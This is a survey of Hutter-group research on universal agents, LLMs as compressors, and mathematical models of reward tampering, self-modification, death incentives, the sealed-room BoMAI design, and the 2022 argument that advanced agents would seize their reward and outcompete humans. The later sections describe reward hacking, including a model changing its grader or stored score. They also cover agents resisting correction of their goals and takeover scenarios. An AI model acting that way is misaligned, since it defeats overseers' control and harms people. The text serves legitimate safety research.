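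*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives a further reason for using such a summary, which is that the agent can return to the same state even though its history never repeats. Once the agent has a good $\Phi$, it can use ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a good summary needs to record only whether the opponent last played rock and whether the agent lost, which gives four states. A list of the opponent's last ten moves would give 59,049 states, and the agent would have to learn about each one separately. Keeping only the opponent's last move would be too coarse, because the opponent behaves differently after winning with rock than after losing with it. Sultan Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), notes that a summary with too much detail slows learning.

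In *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Hutter compares candidate functions by how well a Markov model fits the sequence of states, actions and rewards that each one produces. The sequence always includes rewards because otherwise a function that mapped every history to the same state would score well, since a state that never changes is trivial to predict.

Sunehag and Hutter proved results about the approach's consistency, meaning whether its criterion settles on good summaries as data accumulates. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011), Phuong Nguyen, working with both of them, turned the approach into an algorithm and tested it in several environments. Mayank Daswani, another student in the group, worked on a version of Q-learning, a standard method that needs no model of the environment, for agents that learn from histories.

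The two routes later merged. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng ran CTW on the answers to yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether the infection rate rose in the last step, instead of on its most recent bits. With $D$ questions, the algorithm averages exactly over $2^{2^D}$ models in time proportional to $D$. However, the agent chose its questions at the start and could not add more later.

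### Adding knowledge while the agent runs

Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, removed that restriction. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, accepts new models from a human expert at any time. A new model has no record of its own, so the algorithm assigns it the record of the agent's whole mixture so far. If four models have been running from the start, a fifth model begins with 20% of the total weight, and its later predictions raise or lower that share.

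They tested the agent on rock-paper-scissors, a small taxi problem and an epidemic spreading through a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them. In the epidemic, the agent could vaccinate or quarantine the best-connected people. Every 4,000 steps the program replaced the model with the lowest weight with a new one. The share of useful questions in the new models began at 5% and rose by five percentage points each time.

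Yang-Zhao and colleagues report that the agent did far better than two decision-tree methods on the taxi and epidemic problems, over five runs each. It also learned faster than a version of itself in which each new model started with the low weight of the model it replaced. In rock-paper-scissors it eventually played optimally, but at first it was less stable than U-Tree, probably because new models kept taking weight from models that already worked.

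No human expert took part. The program drew its questions from two prepared lists, one useful and one useless, and the steady improvement was part of the design. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can recognise and adopt a better model when it receives one. It did not test whether people can supply such models, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues concede that their method shifts a huge burden of learning to the expert.

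### Universal agents in a gridworld

Most of the group's experiments tested versions of AIXI. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) was the first paper to compare AIXI with the agents that its critics had designed to explore more.

The agents moved through a maze on a 10×10 grid, starting in a corner. One tile held a dispenser that gave an agent standing on it a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The penalty was 1 for stepping onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The agents could see only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall, so the dispenser looked like any other tile. The best policy was to find the dispenser and stay there, for an average reward of 75 per cycle. Each agent looked 6 steps ahead using 600 simulations per decision, and Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

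Even this small world had too many possible mazes for a mixture over all of them, since a 6×6 grid with two kinds of tile already allows about 70 billion layouts. In the simpler model, the agent therefore knew the maze and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, with 100 equally weighted hypotheses. A second model treated each tile separately, so the agent could also be uncertain about the layout and the payout.

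Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent modelled on AIXI, although it has the guarantee of asymptotic optimality that AIXI lacks. It picks one hypothesis, such as "the dispenser is on this tile", then goes there and waits. It learns little about other tiles while it does this, whereas the Bayesian agent checks new tiles as it moves. Thompson sampling also failed when it picked a tile more than 6 steps away, because any reward there was beyond the planner's horizon. The far corner of the grid is at least 18 steps from the start. The gap narrowed when each agent had a 10-step horizon and the same 100 milliseconds per decision, since planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with all of them.

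The Bayesian agent explored too little, as the theory predicts. It practically stopped exploring after about 150 cycles, and in one 20×20 maze it settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one. It explored more with the second model because that model left it more to learn.

Three other agents sought knowledge instead of reward. Two of them sought outcomes to which their model assigned a low probability, so under the simpler model they stayed at the dispenser to observe its random payouts. The third sought only observations that would change its beliefs, so it stopped seeking out the noise once there was nothing left to learn from it. In one run it explored over 90% of the maze within 440 cycles.

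An agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis not yet ruled out beat the Bayesian agent when the dispenser always gave a reward. This result depended heavily on the setup. All the hypotheses had programs of equal length, so Aslanides and colleagues ranked them by position on the grid, which put tiles near the start first.

These results are consistent with the optimality theorems, which assume perfect planning and describe what happens as time goes to infinity. They show that over a few hundred cycles, with a 6-step horizon, the planner's limits can matter more than which theorem an agent satisfies. They are less informative about AIXI's universal prior, because the experiments weighted 100 hypotheses equally and had no real counterpart to that prior.

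### Language models as compressors

The later DeepMind experiments dropped the planner and studied prediction alone. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) lists Hutter, Veness, Orseau, Catt and Aitchison as authors at Google DeepMind. These listed affiliations are firmer evidence of where they worked than co-authorship alone, and they mean that at least four of the five people with a doctorate on record (Legg, Veness, Leike and Catt) worked there.

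The experiment relies on an exact link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a sequence probability $p$, arithmetic coding can store that sequence in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The CTW mixture gave the string 0101 a probability of 21/256, so storing it would take about 3.6 bits instead of 4. Language models are trained to minimise the same quantity, $-\log_2 p$, so their training also makes them better compressors.

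Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They did not retrain it for images or sound. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Speech | Images | Wikipedia | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
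| gzip | 36.4 | 70.7 | 32.3 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 | 29.9 | 57.9 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 32.2 | 58.5 | 42.9 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (for sound) | 30.9 | 61.9 | 89.5 | 107.8 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 228.2 | 215.8 | 17.0 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 21.0 | 48.0 | 8.3 | 100.8 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its own size | 14,021.0 | 14,048.0 | 14,008.3 | 14,100.8 |

The abstract says Chinchilla compressed images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%, but the detailed results give 48.0% and 21.0%. By either set of figures, it compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, even though it saw only 2,048 bytes at a time. The small network, with 3.2 million parameters, more than doubled the size of images and speech. Chinchilla must therefore have picked up regularities in each new stretch of data as it processed it, which is called in-context learning.

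Chinchilla does much worse in the last row because decompressing the file also requires the model, whose 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. If its compression rate stayed the same, Chinchilla would need to compress about 950 gigabytes of Wikipedia-like text before it beat LZMA2 overall. The small network compresses the Wikipedia text to 17.7% of its original size with its parameters included, which already beats LZMA2.

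Model size can be ignored when measuring how well a finished model predicts, but it matters a great deal in Solomonoff's theory, where each additional bit in a program halves its weight. A 140-gigabyte program would start with a weight of about $2^{-1{,}100{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Delétang and colleagues mention a way to avoid counting the trained model's size, but did not use it because of the computation it requires. The sender and receiver can start with the same untrained network and both train it on the data as they go, so that only the short training script counts as part of the file.

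### Networks trained on random programs

Chinchilla learned from human writing, which is very different from the output of randomly chosen programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the output of such programs.

Suppose a coin toss decides each bit of a program. A particular 10-bit program turns up about once in 1,000 tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so each short program produces more of the data than each long one, in the proportions given by the universal prior. To predict such data as well as possible, a network must weigh the programs that could have produced what it has seen so far. It would converge on Solomonoff's predictor if data, program length and running time were unlimited and the network were able to learn that predictor.

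Grau-Moya and colleagues ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Most purely random programs are uninteresting, so the researchers changed how they sampled them, which raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a change keeps the prior universal. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences.

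The clearest result comes from simpler data generated by random context trees. CTW is the best possible predictor for this data, so it provides an exact standard for comparison. The largest transformer, the kind of network behind language models, matched CTW, and the largest LSTM, an older design, came close to it or matched it. Both networks learned from examples to make the same or nearly the same predictions as CTW, which averages over trees, although nobody had programmed them to do that averaging.

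There is no such standard for the output of random programs, because nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions. All the networks beat a bound based on the length of the program that generated each sequence, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call this bound loose. Transformers trained on program output became slightly more accurate at 15 unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

The transformers failed when sequences grew from 256 to 1,024 symbols, although the LSTMs performed better. This is a serious gap for a predictor meant to be universal, since Solomonoff's guarantee covers sequences of any length. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff's method.

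### Do language models approximate universal prediction?

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that one could regard in-context learning in large language models as a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". Wan and Mei defend a stronger version in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the opposite view in its title, and its subtitle adds that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". The contrast is between exploiting statistical patterns in data and finding the programs that generated it.

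Compression scores alone cannot settle this dispute, because a predictor could score well in either way. A predictor can also come very close to the ideal on average and still be far from it in particular cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how far. Suppose that a network's training loss exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits in total. They proved that in an environment $\mu$ with prior weight $w_\mu$, its expected squared errors add up to at most

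$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

With $\eta=0.01$, the bound is about 22 for an environment with a weight of $2^{-10}$. For a weight of $2^{-40}$ it is about 12 billion, whereas the exact mixture's errors would total at most 28. Li and Teng also proved that errors on the order of the bound can occur in infinitely many environments, so the bound is not just pessimistic.

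In Li and Teng's construction, the network guesses blindly for the 10,000 bits that follow an opening stretch of data whose probability under the mixture is one in a million. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, so the fault would barely show up in training. In an environment that always begins with that stretch, the network makes all 10,000 blind guesses, but averaged over environments according to the prior, the extra error is only of order $\eta$. Li and Teng think this contrast helps explain why models do so well on benchmarks and still fail badly on rare tasks.

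The evidence so far supports a limited version of the claim. Large language models adapt to kinds of data that their training hardly covered, and small networks can learn to match an exact Bayesian mixture when trained on data from it. Neither finding shows that a language model weights hypotheses by program length or has Solomonoff's guarantee in every computable environment, and even a nearly perfect training score would not show this. The failure on longer sequences is evidence against the stronger claim.

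The gap matters more for an agent than for a pure predictor. Li and Teng's theory covers test environments that differ from the training mixture, but if some are $C$ times as common as in training, the error bound grows roughly in proportion to $C\eta$. When an agent plans with such a model, its own choices may lead it into situations that were rare in training.

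## Mathematical models of agents that tamper with reward, modify themselves or shut down

The programs in these experiments could not access the machinery that produced their rewards. A more capable agent might be able to, and if it followed Hutter's formula, it would have no reason to leave that machinery alone. From 2011, members of the group and their collaborators modelled agents that can alter their own observations, goals or rewards, or shut themselves down, and tried to prove what such agents would do.

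### Agents that can deceive themselves

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau began this work with *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box", a program that sits between an agent and the world and changes what the agent observes. The agent supplies the program and decides whether to use it, and its decision depends on what it wants:

- A reward-seeking agent uses the box, which can show it a reward of 1 in every cycle. Without the box, it earns less than that on average.
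- A goal-seeking agent wants to observe as early as possible that it has reached some goal. It uses the box to produce that observation.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its observations correctly. It uses the box because the box's output is easier to predict than the world.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that it could not have predicted. It does not consistently use the box, because a program it wrote itself has little to teach it.

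Suppose a reward-seeking agent earns 0.8 per cycle from honest work and has a discount factor of 0.95. Its future rewards are worth 16 if it keeps working honestly and 20 if it is in the box. If it earns nothing while building the box, it will spend up to four cycles building it, since $20\times 0.95^4\approx 16.3$, but not five.

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the probability it assigned in advance to its whole history $h$ up to a fixed final time. If the box prints only 1s and the agent knows this, $\rho(h)=1$ and the utility is −1, the lowest possible value. Ten tosses of a fair coin in the real world would give a utility of about −0.001.

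The computer scientist Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the first three agents are written formally but are not complete proofs. He also thought the knowledge-seeking agent too specialised to be a general remedy, since people want agents for many other purposes. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he explains that the argument that this agent resists the box assumes that the box cannot generate random output and that the agent cannot already predict the world.

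### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A delusion box changes the agent's evidence but leaves its goal intact. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied agents that can change their own goals. All four authors were at ANU, and the paper and its theorems grew out of a MIRIx workshop.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system still pursues it later. Everitt and colleagues wanted to know exactly when this is true. In their model, with every action the agent both does something in the world and chooses the utility function (or the policy) that it will use from the next cycle on. This exaggerates what a real agent could do to itself, but a proof that an agent will not misuse unlimited access to its own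 goals also covers agents with less access.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of a plan, and they compare three ways of doing this.

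Suppose the agent now averages 0.6 per cycle, would average 0.1 by the original measure once it stopped caring about chess, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows how each kind of agent values its future from the next cycle on.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
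| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | The present one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, since no plan can be worth more than 10. Afterwards it may care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the change will affect how it plays, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its future self would play badly and keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy a realistic agent changes into will act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy does not modify itself.

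The result supports Omohundro's argument only for agents that both foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by their present goals. The realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function if they specified the wrong one. It may also modify itself to stop learning what people value, even if its designers intended it to continue, and it may remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility.

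The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the result of the game, since this would corrupt only the agent's input and leave its utility function unchanged. Everitt and Hutter addressed this problem in a companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). "Wireheading" usually means an agent taking control of its own reward signal. The paper separates the "inner" reward, which reflects the true value of a situation, from the reward the agent observes, and describes any tampering as a function that turns the inner reward into the observed one.

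### Rewards that are wrong

A year later, Everitt and Hutter applied this separation to reward errors of every kind, together with three researchers at DeepMind: Victoria Krakovna, Orseau and Legg. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from an ordinary Markov model, in which the agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward

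$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ may differ from state to state. Ordinary random noise averages out over many visits, but corruption does not, because the same state produces the same error each time.

Their best-known example comes from a real experiment in 2016, when Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same targets. It scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have, but lost every race. In the model, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged along most of the course and inflates it in the lagoon. The same model covers a household robot that learns it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and an agent that deliberately hijacks the signal.

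Without any limit on $C$, no agent can do well. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, counted in true reward. Over a class $\mathcal M$ that contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, they proved that the worst-case regret of any policy $\pi$ up to time $t$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,s_0,t)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\check\pi}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,s_0,t),$$

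where $s_0$ is the starting state. The best policy's worst case is therefore at least half as bad as the worst policy's.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function hides the change. The agent sees the same observations in both, so it behaves identically, and its true rewards over $t$ cycles in the two environments add up to $t$. Suppose the robot can spend 100 cycles either in the shower or baking cakes. In one environment the shower is worth 1 per cycle and cakes are worth nothing, and the other reverses these values. A robot that always showers risks losing all 100 units. One that tosses a coin expects to get 50 in either environment, and no strategy has a better worst case.

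Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful. Even so, an ordinary reward maximiser can lose up to $1-1/n$ per cycle, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt, or 0.99 for 100 such states. A more careful agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one can lose just as much. If it cannot find out which states are corrupt, it prefers whichever observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and that reward may come from a corrupt state.

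### Richer feedback and deliberate imprecision

The careful agent fails because it can learn a state's reward only while in that state, so it can't check a corrupt reward against other evidence. With what Everitt and colleagues call "decoupled" feedback, the agent can learn about a state's reward while in a different state. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can find a state's true reward either by learning it from a state known to be safe or by taking a majority vote among more than $2q$ states. With one corrupt state, observations from three states are enough, because at least two are correct. The agent then learns the true reward function in a finite expected time, and its average regret approaches zero.

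A robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really so valuable. Stories about human life could also help, since an agent can hear about a situation from almost anywhere. An agent that learns by watching a person act is less secure, because the person's actions mainly inform it about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which such an agent misreads the person in one state and stays there permanently. Their positive result also depends on the errors coming from the agent's senses. If a supervisor made the same misjudgement everywhere, most reports would agree on it and the agent would accept it.

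When no such feedback is available, the agent can try less hard. Jessica Taylor's method of quantilisation, in its simplest form here, has the agent find every state with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, pick one of them at random and stay there. With $|\mathcal S|$ states, of which at most $q$ are corrupt, the best choice is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, and the average regret is then at most

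$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2.$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06, while the two maximisers can lose nearly everything under the same conditions. Random choice helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles using the software behind Aslanides's web demonstration of AIXI. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and most other tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent did 100 runs of a million cycles. The table gives the average true reward, and its last column gives the result of an even choice between the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

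| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning, a standard reward maximiser, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did far better with several goal tiles, though its results varied widely between runs because each run depended on one random pick. With a single goal tile and a high threshold, it did much worse than an even choice would predict. The regret bound assumes that good states are common, but they were rare on this grid. Quantilisation therefore suits the boat race, where many winning routes score nearly as well as the lagoon, better than a world where corrupt options outnumber good ones.

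Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later used causal diagrams in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* to study when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward.

### Missing probability as death

Everitt also worked with Jarryd Martin on agents that can die. Because some programs in the universal mixture stop producing output, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts (an observation and a reward) add up to less than 1. After history $h$ and action $a$, the shortfall under an environment $\nu$ is

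$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a),$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts $e$. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read this shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. An agent chooses its next action only after a percept arrives, so if none arrives, it never acts again.

They proved that such an agent behaves as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 forever. Nobody chose this value deliberately, and it makes the agent sensitive to the scale of its rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either earn 0.6 per cycle or take an action that certainly ends its life. If rewards range from 0 to 1, it chooses to live, because 0.6 is better than 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living earns −0.4 per cycle while death still counts as 0, so the agent chooses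 to die. In ordinary reinforcement learning with an endless future, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the agent's choices.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is from one-sided evidence, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one carries a 1% risk of death per cycle and the other is safe. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.99. After 100 cycles they are 0.37 to 1, and after 1,000 cycles about 1 to 23,000, even if the risk is real. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows approaches zero. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, since an agent that always stays away from a cliff edge never gathers evidence that the fall is harmless.

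They suggested using the shifted rewards as a safety device. An agent given only negative rewards would have an incentive to end its own existence, and would do so once it was capable enough, before it became a threat. They described the idea as tentative, since a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and designers would have to give it a safe way to end its existence. Designers would also have to prevent it from doing so until it had been of some use to them.

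### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. They point out that a program may stop printing simply because it is a poor hypothesis with nothing more to predict, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying.

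On this reading, the agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, each of which spreads the missing probability over the possible futures differently. The agent needs a rule for choosing under such beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which here amounts to the expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set.

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the least favourable future pays 0 forever. This gives exactly the same value as death, so the two readings agree in AIXI's usual setting. They differ elsewhere. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always pays 1, and action 2 pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction first. The reward in cycle $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 on either reading. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

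$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\tfrac{2}{3},$$

so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every later cycle, because no smaller reward exists. That adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, and the agent prefers action 2.

The new interpretation also removes the incentive to die under negative rewards. When rewards range from −1 to 0, the least favourable future gives a reward of −1 forever, and subtracting a constant from every reward no longer changes which action the agent prefers. So the proposed safety device works only for agents that treat missing probability as death.

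Wyeth and Hutter's wider aim was to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. They proved that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, meaning one for which events far enough in the future make little difference. A discontinuous utility function may have no optimal policy. For example, if an agent can collect a single payment of $1-1/t$ at any time $t$, it can always get more by waiting another cycle, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. They also proved that for suitable non-negative utilities, a program can approximate the value under ignorance steadily from below. This is not generally possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. They call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

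### An agent in a sealed room

In their joint papers, Michael Cohen and Hutter look for designs that would give a powerful agent no reason to tamper. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward of the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining rewards in it are 0. By the time BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, the episode's rewards are already fixed, so power over that world cannot increase them.

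Like the later agent Mentee, BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions, but the mentor does so for a whole episode at a time. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI consults the mentor less and less and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, which is similar to what they proved for Mentee.

The sealed room alone doesn't guarantee safety, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. One hypothesis is that its reward is the number the operator types, and another is that it is the number stored in the computer, which someone might alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the evidence. If BoMAI believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number.

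To rule this out, Cohen and colleagues changed the prior. Each hypothesis has a limited amount of memory, $\ell$, for predicting what happens during an episode, and its weight includes a factor of $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is less than 1. Tracking the outside world during an episode should take more memory than tracking the room alone. With $\beta=0.5$, needing 100 extra cells of memory divides a hypothesis's weight by $2^{100}$. They proved that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches one as $\beta$ approaches zero.

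The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that would give BoMAI a dangerous incentive needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer indirect evidence for this from a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, where successful programs for larger environments used more memory. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so it does not limit what BoMAI might attempt while it is still learning. The design also does not ensure that BoMAI's answers are true, because BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this by trial and error, since a wrong answer inside a sealed room would not be catastrophic.

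### The 2022 argument about advanced agents

BoMAI was an attempt to escape a problem that Cohen and Hutter later set out in general form with Michael Osborne of Oxford. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the data an agent learns from cannot settle what its reward is about. If people send a high reward when the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. In plain words, the argument assumes that:

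1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis that reward depends on the state of the world over the hypothesis that reward depends on the signal itself.
4. An experiment to find out which hypothesis is right costs little, whichever is true.
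5. With a rich enough choice of actions, the agent can probably intervene in how people provide its reward, unless some theoretical reason rules this out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The argument depends heavily on the third and fourth assumptions. Suppose that a cleaning robot earns 0.8 per cycle and has a discount factor of 0.99, so that honest cleaning is worth 80. As an experiment, it can use one cycle to override the signal so that it reads 1. If reward depends on the signal, the robot can keep doing this forever, for a total of 100. If reward depends on the room being clean, it loses one cycle's reward and ends with 79.2. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the experiment is worth 89.6. It is worth trying even if the robot assigns a probability of only 4%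 to reward depending on the signal.

A robot that gains control of its reward signal has a reason to stop anyone from ever taking it back. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the three researchers conclude that, on their assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave too little for growing food. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, they write that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

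All six assumptions are open to dispute. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption of a rich choice of actions fails for systems that can do only a few simple things, although internet access could change this. The third assumption is a claim about how future systems will generalise, which nobody can prove from the definition of reinforcement learning. The argument would fail at that step if a designer found a way to build in a strong preference for the intended hypothesis.

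### Whether the argument applies to language models

Developers usually train language models in separate episodes. The model writes an answer or carries out a task, a grader scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Even if the model plans for reward, the fourth assumption fails when an episode contains a single reward. In the robot's case, an experiment that loses 0.8 in reward is worthwhile because of the hundred or so cycles that follow. With only one reward to come, the experiment is worth 0.5 at even odds, while honest work is worth 0.8. The experiment would be the better choice only if the signal hypothesis had a probability of more than 80%.

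The second assumption may also fail, because a trained model need not reason about reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, and the finished model usually receives no reward when people use it. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection, including whether models "get reward" in any sense.

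Cohen and Hutter had already given part of the defenders' answer in their paper on BoMAI. Ending an episode doesn't put its reward out of reach, because the reward remains in a computer's memory. A language model is often scored only after it finishes its answer, so a model that can run code might act during the episode to change the grader or the stored score later. A short horizon protects the reward only if the model also believes it cannot influence the score in this way. Longer tasks with many rewards along the way would also restore the fourth assumption.

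A model can also tamper with its reward without planning to. The boat-racing agent found its lagoon by trial and error, and over many training episodes an agent can try things that wouldn't be worth trying in any single one. This supports the claim that trained systems will exploit faulty rewards, but it doesn't establish the stronger conclusion of 2022, which needs an agent that foresees threats to its reward and acts against them over a long period. The argument for that conclusion is weak for a model trained on short answers and becomes stronger as developers train models on longer tasks with more tools.

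### Learning by imitation

If the danger comes from maximising reward, an agent could copy people instead. Cohen and Hutter first tried a compromise. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a cautious agent that asks a human mentor for help less and less often and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. They hoped it would do much better than some mentors, but could show this only in a toy example. The incapacitation theorem had ruled out aiming for asymptotic optimality, the only stronger guarantee available.

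Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one.

One objection is that no human has ever had the chance, so history is weak evidence about what a person, or a good copy of one, would do with far greater power. This objection is weaker against the second half of the argument, since someone who seized power would probably still want people to exist. But that half addresses only the risk of extinction, not the risk of tyranny.

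Most of the paper answers six arguments by other writers, most of which describe part of the imitator taking control of the whole. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that good prediction requires a subroutine that decides what to think about. This subroutine has the goal of predicting accurately and might seize the world's resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine would have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. So far those choices have affected only a computation, and a model of the computation alone is simpler and fits the past equally well.

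Paul Christiano makes another argument, in which the imitator gives serious weight to the hypothesis that alien beings are broadcasting its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a chosen moment. To reproduce the data, the beings would have to pick our world at random from the many they might want to influence. Cohen and Hutter answer that a hypothesis that specifies our world directly, without the beings, is shorter. Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct.

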